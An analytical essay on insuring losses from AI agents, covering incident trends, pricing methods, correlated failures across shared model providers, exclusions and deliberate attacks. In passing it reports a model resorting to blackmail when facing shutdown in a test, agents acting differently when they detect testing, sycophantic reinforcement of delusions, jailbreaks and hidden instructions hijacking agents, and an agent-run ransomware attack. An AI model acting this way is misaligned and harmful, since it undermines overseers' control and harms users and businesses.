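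An insurer can't infer much about frequency from a count of incidents without also knowing how much people use the technology. Trout and colleagues publish an analysis in which AIUC tries to measure both. Its incident index averages four series: incident reports, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI about matters like banned accounts, and similar disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

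An index of incidents rose from 1 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2025, while an index of usage rose from 1 to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. AIUC recalculated this ratio with one or two data series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

That check cannot detect a bias that affects several series at once. Journalists lose interest in ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention that AI attracts. Underreporting alone could make AI look safer. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement, a 12.5% fall in OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message from 2024 to 2025.

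Trout and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The index has three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. It combines actual harm, misuse that companies prevented, and unproven allegations. Most of the usage is by consumers, while agent insurance is for businesses. They call the result directional, which seems right, and an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

The exercise does support basing premiums on usage. If a deployer's usage grows and its incidents per unit of use fall at the index's rates, it will still have almost four times as many incidents after two years. A premium based on headcount or revenue could fail to reflect any of that increase. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage figures from model providers, much as some car insurers collect driving data.

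### Engineering judgement

Insurers have covered new technologies before by asking engineers what might go wrong. The most encouraging example is nuclear power, described in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A 1981 study inferred from the premiums charged by US nuclear insurers that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, commissioned by the US government, estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

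The insurers deserve some credit, but perhaps less than the comparison suggests. The 1-in-400 figure is inferred from premiums, which also have to cover expenses, capital and a safety margin, so an insurer that overcharges can look like a good forecaster. Trout and colleagues claim only that the estimate had the right order of magnitude, and an error within that range can still leave an insurer short of money. In the pool of 1,000, the insurer held enough to pay 19 claims, but it would face about 30 if the true chance of a loss were 3% instead of 1%.

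Nuclear insurers could also inspect what they insured. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings of individual sites correlate with assessments by the regulator and the industry's own safety body, so they seem to have distinguished safer plants from more dangerous ones. A reactor stays much the same for years after an inspection. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so an engineer's opinion of an agent could be out of date before the policy expires.

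Cyber insurance is a closer precedent. Zhu notes that cyber insurers priced policies from scenarios and exposure estimates before they had extensive claims data, and he expects agent insurers to do the same. According to Trout, the NotPetya malware cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet claims in the cyber market that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. But cyber policies excluded or capped many of the worst scenarios, so the low figure is evidence that insurers could price the risks they agreed to cover, not cyber risk as a whole.

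Insurers' judgement has failed badly when nobody thought of the danger. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered business interruption did not foresee long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers are competent at pricing dangers they recognise, even with little data, but poor at pricing those they have not considered. This is a particular problem with agents because they can reach a goal by means that nobody specified.

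### Test scores

An insurer can also test the agent before it sells a policy. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, give an early example of turning error rates into money. Their system decides whether a patient has COVID-19, so it can raise a false alarm or miss an infection. They price a false alarm as the value of the work that a healthy person loses in quarantine. To calculate this, they multiply the value of a day's work by the days of quarantine and by the 20% by which they assume productivity falls at home.

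Suppose a false alarm sends a healthy person into quarantine for ten days, and that person's work is worth $200 a day. Each false alarm costs $2,000. If the system tests 10,000 healthy people and wrongly flags 2% of them, the false alarms will cost $400,000. Ge and Zhu add an allowance for errors that nobody can foresee, and they expect this allowance to shrink as people learn more about AI.

The method suits this system because it does one job, can go wrong in two ways, and makes mistakes with costs that are fairly easy to estimate. An agent that handles a company's purchasing has no such short list. Trout and colleagues nevertheless propose a formula with the same core:

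premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × loading for accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Accumulation means losses that could hit many policyholders at once. Ordinary performance tests would estimate the probability of failure by measuring how often the agent fails at realistic tasks. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, would help estimate how bad a failure could get. These tests examine the system that the insurer is about to cover, which is an advantage over old claims because two agents built on the same model can have very different safeguards and permissions.

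Costly failures should be rare, so an insurer would need an enormous number of tests to estimate how often they happen. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a harmful mistake. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% per task. If the agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, that would mean an average of 30 harmful mistakes a month. To show with 95% confidence that such an agent has at most a 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer would need about 36 million tests without a harmful mistake.

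Automation makes large numbers of tests affordable. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, finds failures far more quickly than random trials do, but it does not show how often those failures will occur in normal use. Zhu makes a related point about safety tests by AI developers. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 model sometimes resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario where it faced being shut down. An insurer can conclude from this that the behaviour is possible, but cannot estimate how many claims to expect. Some agents may also behave differently when they detect a test.

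Test scores are therefore better for ranking applicants than for setting the overall price level. An insurer can reasonably charge less to cover an agent that resists attacks and cannot delete data. Nobody has yet published evidence of how well agents' test scores predict claims.

### Pricing from an agent's actions

A third approach looks at what agents do at work, as recorded in a trace, the log of an agent's messages and the tools it called. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an insurer should price an episode rather than a model or a product, because the same command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. An episode, their unit of insurance, consists of one customer, one task and the resulting trace, for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions.

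The method scores every action on five features: whether anyone can reverse it, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly the log would connect it to a loss. Reversibility matters most, because the formula multiplies the rest of the score by it. Reading a file scores zero however sensitive the file is, while a permanent deletion gets the maximum. An episode's overall score gives 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the most dangerous ones, so that one dangerous action still raises the score noticeably when hundreds of others are safe.

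The expected claim for an episode is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- p is the chance that the episode leads to a claim, which rises with its score.
- v is how well the log ties the loss to the agent, from 0 to 1.
- ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps.
- S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit. E means the average over possible losses.

For instance, take a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss, with v at 0.8, a customer share of 10%, a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. The insurer would pay at most $50,000, so the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $720. The premium is that amount plus a margin for expenses and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

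Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must repair some software and then update a live database. Six steps that only search or read add nothing to the score. When the agent rewrites the live records without a trial run, the estimated chance of failure rises from 5.9% to 22.6%. With $29,200 at stake, the premium for this one job comes to $12,324. No sensible customer would pay that when a human review at a software company costs about $80, by the paper's own figures. The calculation is more useful as a reason to stop the agent and ask a person.

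In the main result, from 25,000 simulated episodes, a single price for everyone missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and trace-based pricing cut the error to $569. But the simulation first chose each episode's true chance of failure, then generated the trace from that number with a little random noise, so the trace contained most of the information needed to estimate it. The single price was also a weak baseline. The simulated customers ranged from document readers with average assets of $2,000 to financial firms with $250,000, and any underwriter would charge those two differently without looking at a trace.

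Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, but assigned the dollar losses using their own rules. When they left out one type of customer while setting prices and then tested the prices on that type, the average error fell by 69% for financial customers and by more than 90% for the other three. Much of this accuracy is again built into the test, because the prices and the losses depend on the same trace scores.

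Predicting which tasks real agents fail is a tougher test of the scores. On 5,000 SWE-smith traces, the scoring method reached an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it would rank a random failure as riskier than a random success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls reached only 0.676, so the crudeness of the formula doesn't fully explain the weak result. The test also measured failed coding tasks, which usually don't lead to insurance claims.

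Traces were more useful for deciding when a person should step in. On the 1,000 real traces, reviewing 18.8% of episodes cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of episodes. More accurate premiums did not reduce these losses, since they only change who pays. Experts accepted 295 of 300 economic labels unchanged, but they were checking suggested answers, and they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues describe their results as "policy-ordering and market-design evidence, not final actuarial rates", and neither simulated losses nor dollar amounts that researchers attach to real traces are actual claims.

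Their main theorem concerns how many comparable episodes an insurer needs before trace-based prices reliably beat a single price. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number grows with

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

Here B is the largest possible claim, R is the limit on the size of the trace measurements, d is the number of features, and Δ is how much of the variation in expected claims is explained by the customer's details and the trace. A defined role keeps d finite. For example, with five features per action and at most 50 actions, d is at most 250. There is no such limit for an agent that may do anything, so Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can use this method to price only agents with bounded roles.

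The mathematics does not fully support that conclusion, because it gives conditions under which trace pricing works without proving that it fails in every other case. Xu and colleagues accept that software could compress an open-ended agent's behaviour into a manageable set of features. They object that customers and claims adjusters could not check what the policy covered, which is a good practical argument but not a mathematical proof. The result also assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution, but a model update can suddenly change that distribution.

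### What insurers can price in each band

Insurers can price routine losses without a history of claims, but with a wide margin of error. They can estimate the cost of an incident from similar human mistakes, use tests and traces to compare applicants, and reprice at each renewal. Low policy limits keep a wrong estimate from ruining the insurer. Uncertainty still raises premiums. If the insurer of the 1,000 deployers cannot tell whether the chance of a loss is 1% or 2%, and charges for 2% to be safe, the premium rises from $15,600 to about $30,000, which some firms will not pay. Routine losses are easiest to price for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, and much harder to price for general assistants with access to everything.

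Insurers can only partly measure losses that share a cause. They can estimate what a faulty model would cost each customer, but they can't tell from tests of one agent how many other firms would suffer at the same time. Trout and colleagues know of demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but of no such attack that has caused a major loss. Insurers therefore have to set the price using scenarios and judgement. Cyber insurers managed this with NotPetya, which gives some reason for confidence as long as policies have firm limits.

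Insurers have almost no data for estimating the chance of a catastrophic loss. Selling more policies does not help, because one catastrophe would hit the whole market, so each year provides only one observation. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a yearly chance of 26%. At that rate, the expected loss from a $50 billion event is $13 billion a year, compared with $50 million if the true chance is one in 1,000. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they would charge leading AI developers 6% to 10% of the policy limit for catastrophe cover, compared with the 0.05% to 0.5% typical of cyber insurance. Even at those prices, he doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million, a hundredth of the $50 billion threshold.

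## How far do losses at different policyholders come together?

The pool of 1,000 deployers had a low premium because their losses were independent. But real deployers share suppliers, so their insurer can receive hundreds of claims in one week because of a flaw at one supplier.

### A flaw in a shared model

Suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes 100 extra claims of $1 million each. The expected loss rises only from $10 million to $11 million. But an insurer that wants to be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200 must plan for a flaw that occurs, on average, once in 100 years. The amount it must be able to pay rises from about $19 million to about $110 million, which covers the 100 claims from the flaw and the usual ten.

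The insurer now needs $99 million on top of its expected claims, compared with $9 million before. At 10% a year, this capital costs $9,900 per policy instead of $900. The premium becomes ($11,000 + $9,900) ÷ 0.7, or about $29,900. That is almost double the original $15,600, although the average loss is only 10% higher.

The answer depends heavily on how often the flaw strikes, which nobody can estimate accurately. If the insurer believes it strikes once in 250 years, its 1-in-200-year bill drops to around $21 million and it will charge little more than before. It will be almost $90 million short if the flaw strikes.

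An insurer that also covers other risks, such as hurricanes, needs less extra capital to cover agents. It can hold some of the same capital against both, because large losses from a hurricane and from a faulty model are unlikely to occur in the same year. The $9,900 is the cost of capital for an insurer that covers only agents.

### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Xu and colleagues give a formula that shows why selling more policies does not remove this risk. In most years, each firm's loss depends on its own luck and averages M₀. With probability q, a shared failure raises the average to M₁. As the pool grows, the variance of the average loss per firm (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

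q × (1 − q) × (M₁ − M₀)²

The formula does not include the number of policies, so adding more cannot push the variance below this level. In the example, q is 1%, M₀ is $10,000 and M₁ is $110,000. As the pool grows, the variance approaches 0.01 × 0.99 × $100,000², so the standard deviation approaches about $9,950 per firm, or 90% of the $11,000 expected loss. With 1,000 firms, it is 95% of the expected loss. Increasing the pool a hundredfold therefore lowers it only to about 90%, whereas without the shared flaw the same increase cut it from 31% to 3%.

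Capital follows the same pattern. With 100,000 deployers, a flaw that hits one firm in ten causes 10,000 extra claims, and the insurer needs $9.9 billion in capital beyond its expected claims. Holding that capital still costs $9,900 per policy, compared with $80 in the large pool without a shared flaw. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support for such losses, however well they price individual agents.

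### What deployers have in common

The greatest concentration is in the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A provider could introduce a bug or misjudge the effect of a deliberate change to a model's behaviour. It could also retire a model that thousands of firms have built their agents around, forcing them all to switch to an unfamiliar one at about the same time.

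Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A failure at one of them is more likely to stop agents than to make them misbehave, and cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years.

Agents also share applications and tools. Researchers found a vulnerability that could have leaked customer records from every agent on Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, so a weakness in the protocol could affect customers of all the model providers.

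A faulty tool can cause harm even without an attacker. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which agents using six models from three families had to finish a task, often with a tool he had broken. The agents reacted to error messages, but when a tool returned bad data in the expected format, they tended to carry on. Telling them to check each result didn't help. If a popular price feed began to return wrong figures, agents from competing providers might well all trade on them.

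Some weaknesses seem common to the technology as a whole. For example, researchers have found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards of many different models, though they cause harm only if an attacker uses them.

A legal change can affect every deployer, whatever model it uses. If an appeal court rules that firms are strictly liable for what their agents do, claims that would have failed before will succeed. If the ruling doubles the number of valid claims in the original pool, the insurer will owe about $20 million but hold only $19 million. It can raise prices at the next renewal, but it has already sold this year's policies, and perhaps earlier ones that still cover the disputed events. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. An insurer can reduce this risk by selling in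 several countries, since a ruling in one does not bind courts in another.

Failures that spread from one agent to another are the hardest to foresee. For example, a supplier's pricing agent might misread a delay as a shortage and double its prices. Buyers' agents might then stock up, and other pricing agents might take the extra orders as evidence of a shortage. Every agent after the first may be working as its owner intended. Trout and colleagues compare such loops to stock market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another's sales. The real cases so far are minor. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat got it to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures between agents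 full-time.

### GPT-4o and CrowdStrike

In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. Many users found that it had become sycophantic, even reinforcing people's delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. The model was doing roughly what OpenAI had trained it to do, so there was no bug to find. Trout and colleagues use the case to show how one provider's decision can change the risk for all its customers at once.

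The update mainly affected a chatbot, and it is not known to have caused many insurance claims. An agent with the same tendency could cause larger losses. If thousands of firms let it handle refunds, it might give in to customers who push hard enough. Yet many of those firms would lose only a few thousand dollars each, which is less than a typical business deductible, so insurers could pay very little even if the total loss were large.

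In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated soon afterwards that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Another modelling firm, Parametrix, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Large companies had high deductibles and low limits relative to their losses, and many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours.

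These estimates were early, but they put the insured loss far below the total US cost of tens of billions of dollars. Private insurers can survive a shared-cause loss of this size, but they did so partly because their customers bore most of it. Agents could also do damage that is harder to reverse, since technicians could restart a crashed computer but may be unable to recover a deleted database or a payment to a stranger.

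### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An insurer might try to spread the risk by covering firms that use different providers. Suppose the 1,000 deployers divide equally among three providers. Each provider's model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, and a flaw again affects one in ten of that model's users. The expected loss is still $11 million, but a single flaw now causes about 33 extra claims instead of 100. The 1-in-200-year bill falls from $110 million to about $46 million, and the premium from $29,900 to about $20,700. But if all three models have the same flaw, the insurer again faces 100 extra claims.

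*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of this question. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

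| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice | Extra agreement within one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 2 percentage points |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 7 percentage points |

The last column suggests that changing supplier may do little to diversify the risk. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed only slightly more than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as size and design. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so different providers' models may make more of the same errors as they improve.

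Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to what deployers do. Twenty employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with under 1% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, so the gap overstates the shared error. An applicant rejected by all 20 employers could sue each of them if the rejections were unlawful.

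The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both have failed, so it is not a good measure of the correlation between claims. An insurer cares more about how often the models fail together, because a wrong payment costs money whether or not another firm's agent made the same one.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same data and raised a more basic objection. Two students who pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will look alike even if neither has copied. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. They also found a problem with their own correction. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the questions they fail because of it will look hard, and the correction will hide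 what the models have in common. They could not tell whether question difficulty or a shared blind spot explained the agreement on Helm.

For an insurer, the timing of losses matters more than this dispute. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, but deployers mostly give their agents different work on different days. Two models with the same weakness will therefore cause claims in different months, unless many agents face the same problem at once. That could happen after a change in tax rules, or if a website they all consult publishes a misleading page.

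More recent work finds moderate overlap in different models' errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer. The average was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a better guide to independence than the provider's name. They compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, using a compression program to detect patterns shared by two models. The pairs with the least similar answers scored 0.086 for shared errors, and those with the most similar scored 0.167. An insurer could run this test without seeing inside the models, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tried it on agents with tools.

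Coding tests measure joint failure more directly. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.41 between two models' failures, where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail on the same tasks. When given advice drawn from one model's reasoning, the other model solved 47% of the tasks that only it had failed, but 21% of those that both had failed.

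*ProbeAgent* (2026) examined complete agents and collected 1,244 failures from 347 simulated environments. Some specific errors persisted when the model or the software around it changed. But agents with related set-ups shared more failures, so changing the set-up should reduce shared failures somewhat.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, offer a useful way to interpret a correlation. They found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. If N agents have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

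N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents on one model count as about 1.4, and ten on different models as about 2.2. The models were small, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably exaggerates the overlap.

The formula also applies to the insurance pool. In the example with the shared flaw, the correlation between any two firms' losses is only about 0.009. Yet 1,000 such firms spread the insurer's risk no better than 99 independent ones, and 100,000 firms no better than 110. A correlation far below any in these studies can therefore remove most of the benefit of pooling, so an insurer can't dismiss the problem just because the measured overlap between models is modest.

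Switching providers therefore diversifies some of the risk. A botched update like GPT-4o's or a bug in one company's servers should affect only that provider's clients, but weaknesses that models pick up from similar training data will not be confined to one provider. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen also warn that losses can spread between firms with different providers. The fair premium for the three-provider pool is probably between $20,700 and $29,900, but nobody has the data to narrow that range.

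### Backups, multiple models and fast patching

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why accumulation may be less severe than the market shares suggest. Most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. Each provider also runs several families of models, such as fast, lightweight ones and slower reasoning ones. These families tend to fail in different ways, so a provider's customers may not all be exposed to the same flaw.

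Backups work well when a model stops responding, because software can detect the outage and switch to another model. They help much less when the model keeps producing plausible but wrong results. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues failures in gateways, the software that routes requests between providers. The most serious failures returned the normal signal for success and passed every health check while they corrupted data. The catalogue has only five entries, and both researchers work for Metriqual, a company with an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Backups can also become overloaded and fail if every customer of one provider moves to the other two in the same hour.

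A firm could instead have a second model check the first, but both may make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the mistaken models could outvote the correct one.

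Fast patching is perhaps the best reason for optimism. Liability insurers have suffered heavy losses from toxic substances that harmed people for decades before anyone claimed. Developers rebuild much of the technology behind agents every few months, and providers have fixed known flaws quickly, so a hidden defect has less time to build up claims. But each new version can also introduce a flaw into every customer's system at once, and a patch that takes a week is too late if an agent can empty an account in a minute.

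### Provider failure against the six criteria

Leung and colleagues give a reason for each of their verdicts on the failure of a shared model provider.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance occurrence | Yes | Nobody can predict the date, and deployers do not choose it |
| Measurable odds and size | Partly | Providers publish reports on past incidents, but there are few to learn from |
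| Independence | No | Every firm that uses the model is exposed at the same moment |
| Bounded largest loss | No | The number of users is large and growing |
| A premium both sides accept | No | A price that reflected the largest joint loss would be more than firms will pay |
| No intentional loss or moral hazard | Yes | Deployers do not control what the provider does |

They consider the independence of losses and the premium to be the hardest conditions to meet. They also find the usual methods for natural disasters hard to apply. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its wind speed gives a rough guide to the damage, but there is no similar measure for a model that begins to mishandle one type of request.

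Losses are plainly not independent, but the conclusions about their size and the premium are too strong as general statements. Policy limits cap what the insurer can lose, even if they don't limit losses to the economy as a whole. An insurer with 1,000 policies of $1 million each can lose at most $1 billion if each limit covers the whole year. Leung and colleagues also give no figure for the premium, and the example suggests that it depends on how many users a failure harms. When the flaw affects one firm in ten, cover costs $29,900, which some firms would pay. If it affects all 1,000, the expected loss doubles to $20 million and the insurer needs about $990 million in extra capital. The premium then rises to about $170,000 for a policy that pays at most $1 million, which hardly anyone would buy.

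The moral hazard verdict is also a little generous. Deployers can't control their provider, but they choose it and decide whether to pay for a backup. Leung and colleagues themselves warn that a second supplier helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal". A firm with full cover against provider failure has less reason to test whether its backup works.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, a co-author of Trout and colleagues' report, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Aon was still warning of such losses in November 2026 (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

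### Keeping the rest of the book insurable

An insurer that can't carry this part of agent risk can still cover the rest by excluding losses from a failure at the model provider, as some policies already do. In the example, the premium then returns to $15,600, and each deployer bears its own loss if the model fails.

A sublimit, a lower limit for one type of loss, is a compromise. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million for ordinary losses but only $100,000 when the cause is a flaw in the shared model. The 100 extra claims now cost the insurer $10 million instead of $100 million. Its 1-in-200-year bill is about $21 million, and the premium is about $16,000. For an extra $400 a year, the deployer recovers $100,000 of a $1 million loss from a shared failure and bears the rest. Zhu also recommends separate aggregate limits for AI, which cap a policy's total payout for AI losses. Leung and colleagues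 expect sublimits and exclusions for provider failures to spread before any larger scheme for sharing these losses appears.

To set sublimits, an insurer needs exposure mapping, which means recording which model, cloud host and tools each policyholder uses and adding up the limits behind each one. If 450 of the 1,000 deployers rely on one provider, the insurer has up to $450 million exposed to that provider. It can charge the next applicant who uses that provider more, lower that applicant's sublimit, or look for customers who use other providers. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks these figures for AI agents, although cyber insurers do something similar for cloud services. Tracking is difficult partly because dependence can be indirect. A firm may buy scheduling software without knowing which model runs the agent inside it, and the supplier may change the model during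 the policy.

An insurer must also be able to tell a shared failure from an ordinary one after the loss. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database and the policy excludes provider failures. The cause may be a new version of the model, or the deployer may have given the agent too much access. The insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it will probably have to pay if nobody can establish the cause. Trout and colleagues therefore consider exclusions for upstream failures unenforceable without adequate logs. The logs need to record at least the model's version, the instructions it received and the tools it called. Sublimits have the same weakness, because the deployer in the example would receive $1 million for its own mistake but $100,000 for the provider's.

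Running the agent again may not show whether the model caused a loss. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same task with working tools ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a second run, whether it goes well or badly, does not establish whether the model was at fault the first time. The provider may have better evidence, but it has little reason to volunteer it when customers could sue.

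Comparing claims from different policyholders may show whether their losses had a shared cause. If 40 policyholders using the same model version lose data on the same afternoon, a shared cause is much more likely than 40 separate mistakes. An insurer with a large share of the market could see that pattern in its own claims. If the 40 firms are spread across 20 insurers, each insurer will see about two claims, and the insurers will recognise the shared cause only if they compare records.

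## Is harm that an agent or attacker pursues on purpose still insurable?

A flawed model update can hit 100 firms at once by accident, but a person or an agent causes other losses on purpose. A thief might trick a company's agent into sending him money, or an agent might break into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Insurers have sold burglary cover for more than a century, even though insurance depends on chance and burglars act deliberately.

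### Accidental from whose point of view?

Insurers require fortuity, meaning that a loss must be accidental from the policyholder's point of view. A shopkeeper can't claim for burning down his own shop, but he can claim if an arsonist burns it down, even though both fires are deliberate. The standard US general liability policy applies a similar rule to harm to other people, excluding injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

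Courts disagree about what "expected" means. Some apply the exclusion only if the policyholder knew that harm was practically certain, and others apply it if a reasonable firm would have known that harm was very likely. The exclusion usually doesn't apply just because the harm was foreseeable. Negligence generally involves foreseeable harm, so a liability policy that excluded all of it would cover very little.

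A deliberate act by someone inside the policyholder's own organisation can also count as an accident. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee abused a student at a school where the company was working. The student sued the company for negligently hiring and supervising the employee. California's Supreme Court held that the abuse, though deliberate, could be an accident from the company's point of view.

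Leung and colleagues put a company's false claims about its use of AI outside conventional insurance because the policyholder intends them. A deployer whose agent is hacked did not intend the harm, so that reason does not apply. The harder question is whether an insurer can estimate how often hackers will succeed.

### Attackers choose their targets

Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the firm with the weakest defences. Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal $100,000 and each attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour. He will only attack firms where his chance of success is above 5%. He won't attack a firm where he would succeed 1% of the time, so that firm will have no claims on its record.

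If an AI agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, any firm where the chance of success is above 0.05% becomes worth attacking. If ten criminals a year then try the firm with the perfect record, its yearly chance of a loss rises from almost nothing to nearly 10%, even though its defences haven't changed and its record accurately reflected its risk when attacks cost more.

Defences can also move losses from one firm to another. Suppose attackers cause ten $1 million losses a year among 1,000 firms, and 500 of the firms install better protection. The insurer halves the part of the protected firms' premiums that pays for expected losses, so it now collects $7.5 million for claims instead of $10 million. If the attackers turn to the other 500 firms, there will still be ten losses. The discount is sound only if the insurer also charges the unprotected firms more.

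Some models of cyber insurance account for attackers who adapt. Zhu and a co-author treat the policyholder, the attacker and the insurer as players in one game. The insurer sets the policy terms, expecting the policyholder to adjust its defences and the attacker to respond. This is a better starting point than a fixed probability of 1%, but the insurer has to guess what the attacker wants and what resources an attack takes. Zhu also points to research on image recognition, where defences that seemed to work could fail against stronger attacks. Similarly, an agent that passes a security test has resisted only the methods the testers tried.

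Insurers cover some kinds of deliberate harm by outsiders much more readily than others. Theft is the easiest to insure because there are many thieves, they mostly act separately, and each can take only a limited amount. Terrorism is much harder. There are few attackers, they want to cause as much damage as possible, and one successful attack can cost billions, so large-scale cover in the US now relies on government support. Cybercrime falls in between. Most cybercriminals want money, so they have little reason to destroy a victim that might pay, but one attacker can reach thousands of firms in a day.

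Attacks on AI agents could resemble either theft or terrorism. A fraudster who talks one firm's agent into giving him an undeserved refund causes a routine loss, much like shoplifting. If he finds a hidden instruction that works on every agent using a popular model, he can repeat the fraud on any of them until someone fixes the weakness. Insurers can price the routine losses from experience with theft and fraud, but they need firm coverage limits for attacks that work on many agents.

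### A ransomware attack run by an agent

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first such attack run from start to finish by a language model. The agent broke into one company system, used it to reach a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code and corrected one failed step in 31 seconds.

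People still carried out part of the ransomware attack. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also had a password that it hadn't taken from the victim's systems, so someone had probably obtained it earlier. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, therefore overstates the agent's independence when it describes an attack "with no person directing it". For an insurer, the attack is still a crime by a human outsider, and the deployer or company attacked did not intend the loss.

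The agent's incompetence also made the attack more expensive. It created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered its records by paying. The payment address may also have been wrong. It matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, and Clark could not tell whether the model had made it up or the criminal controlled it.

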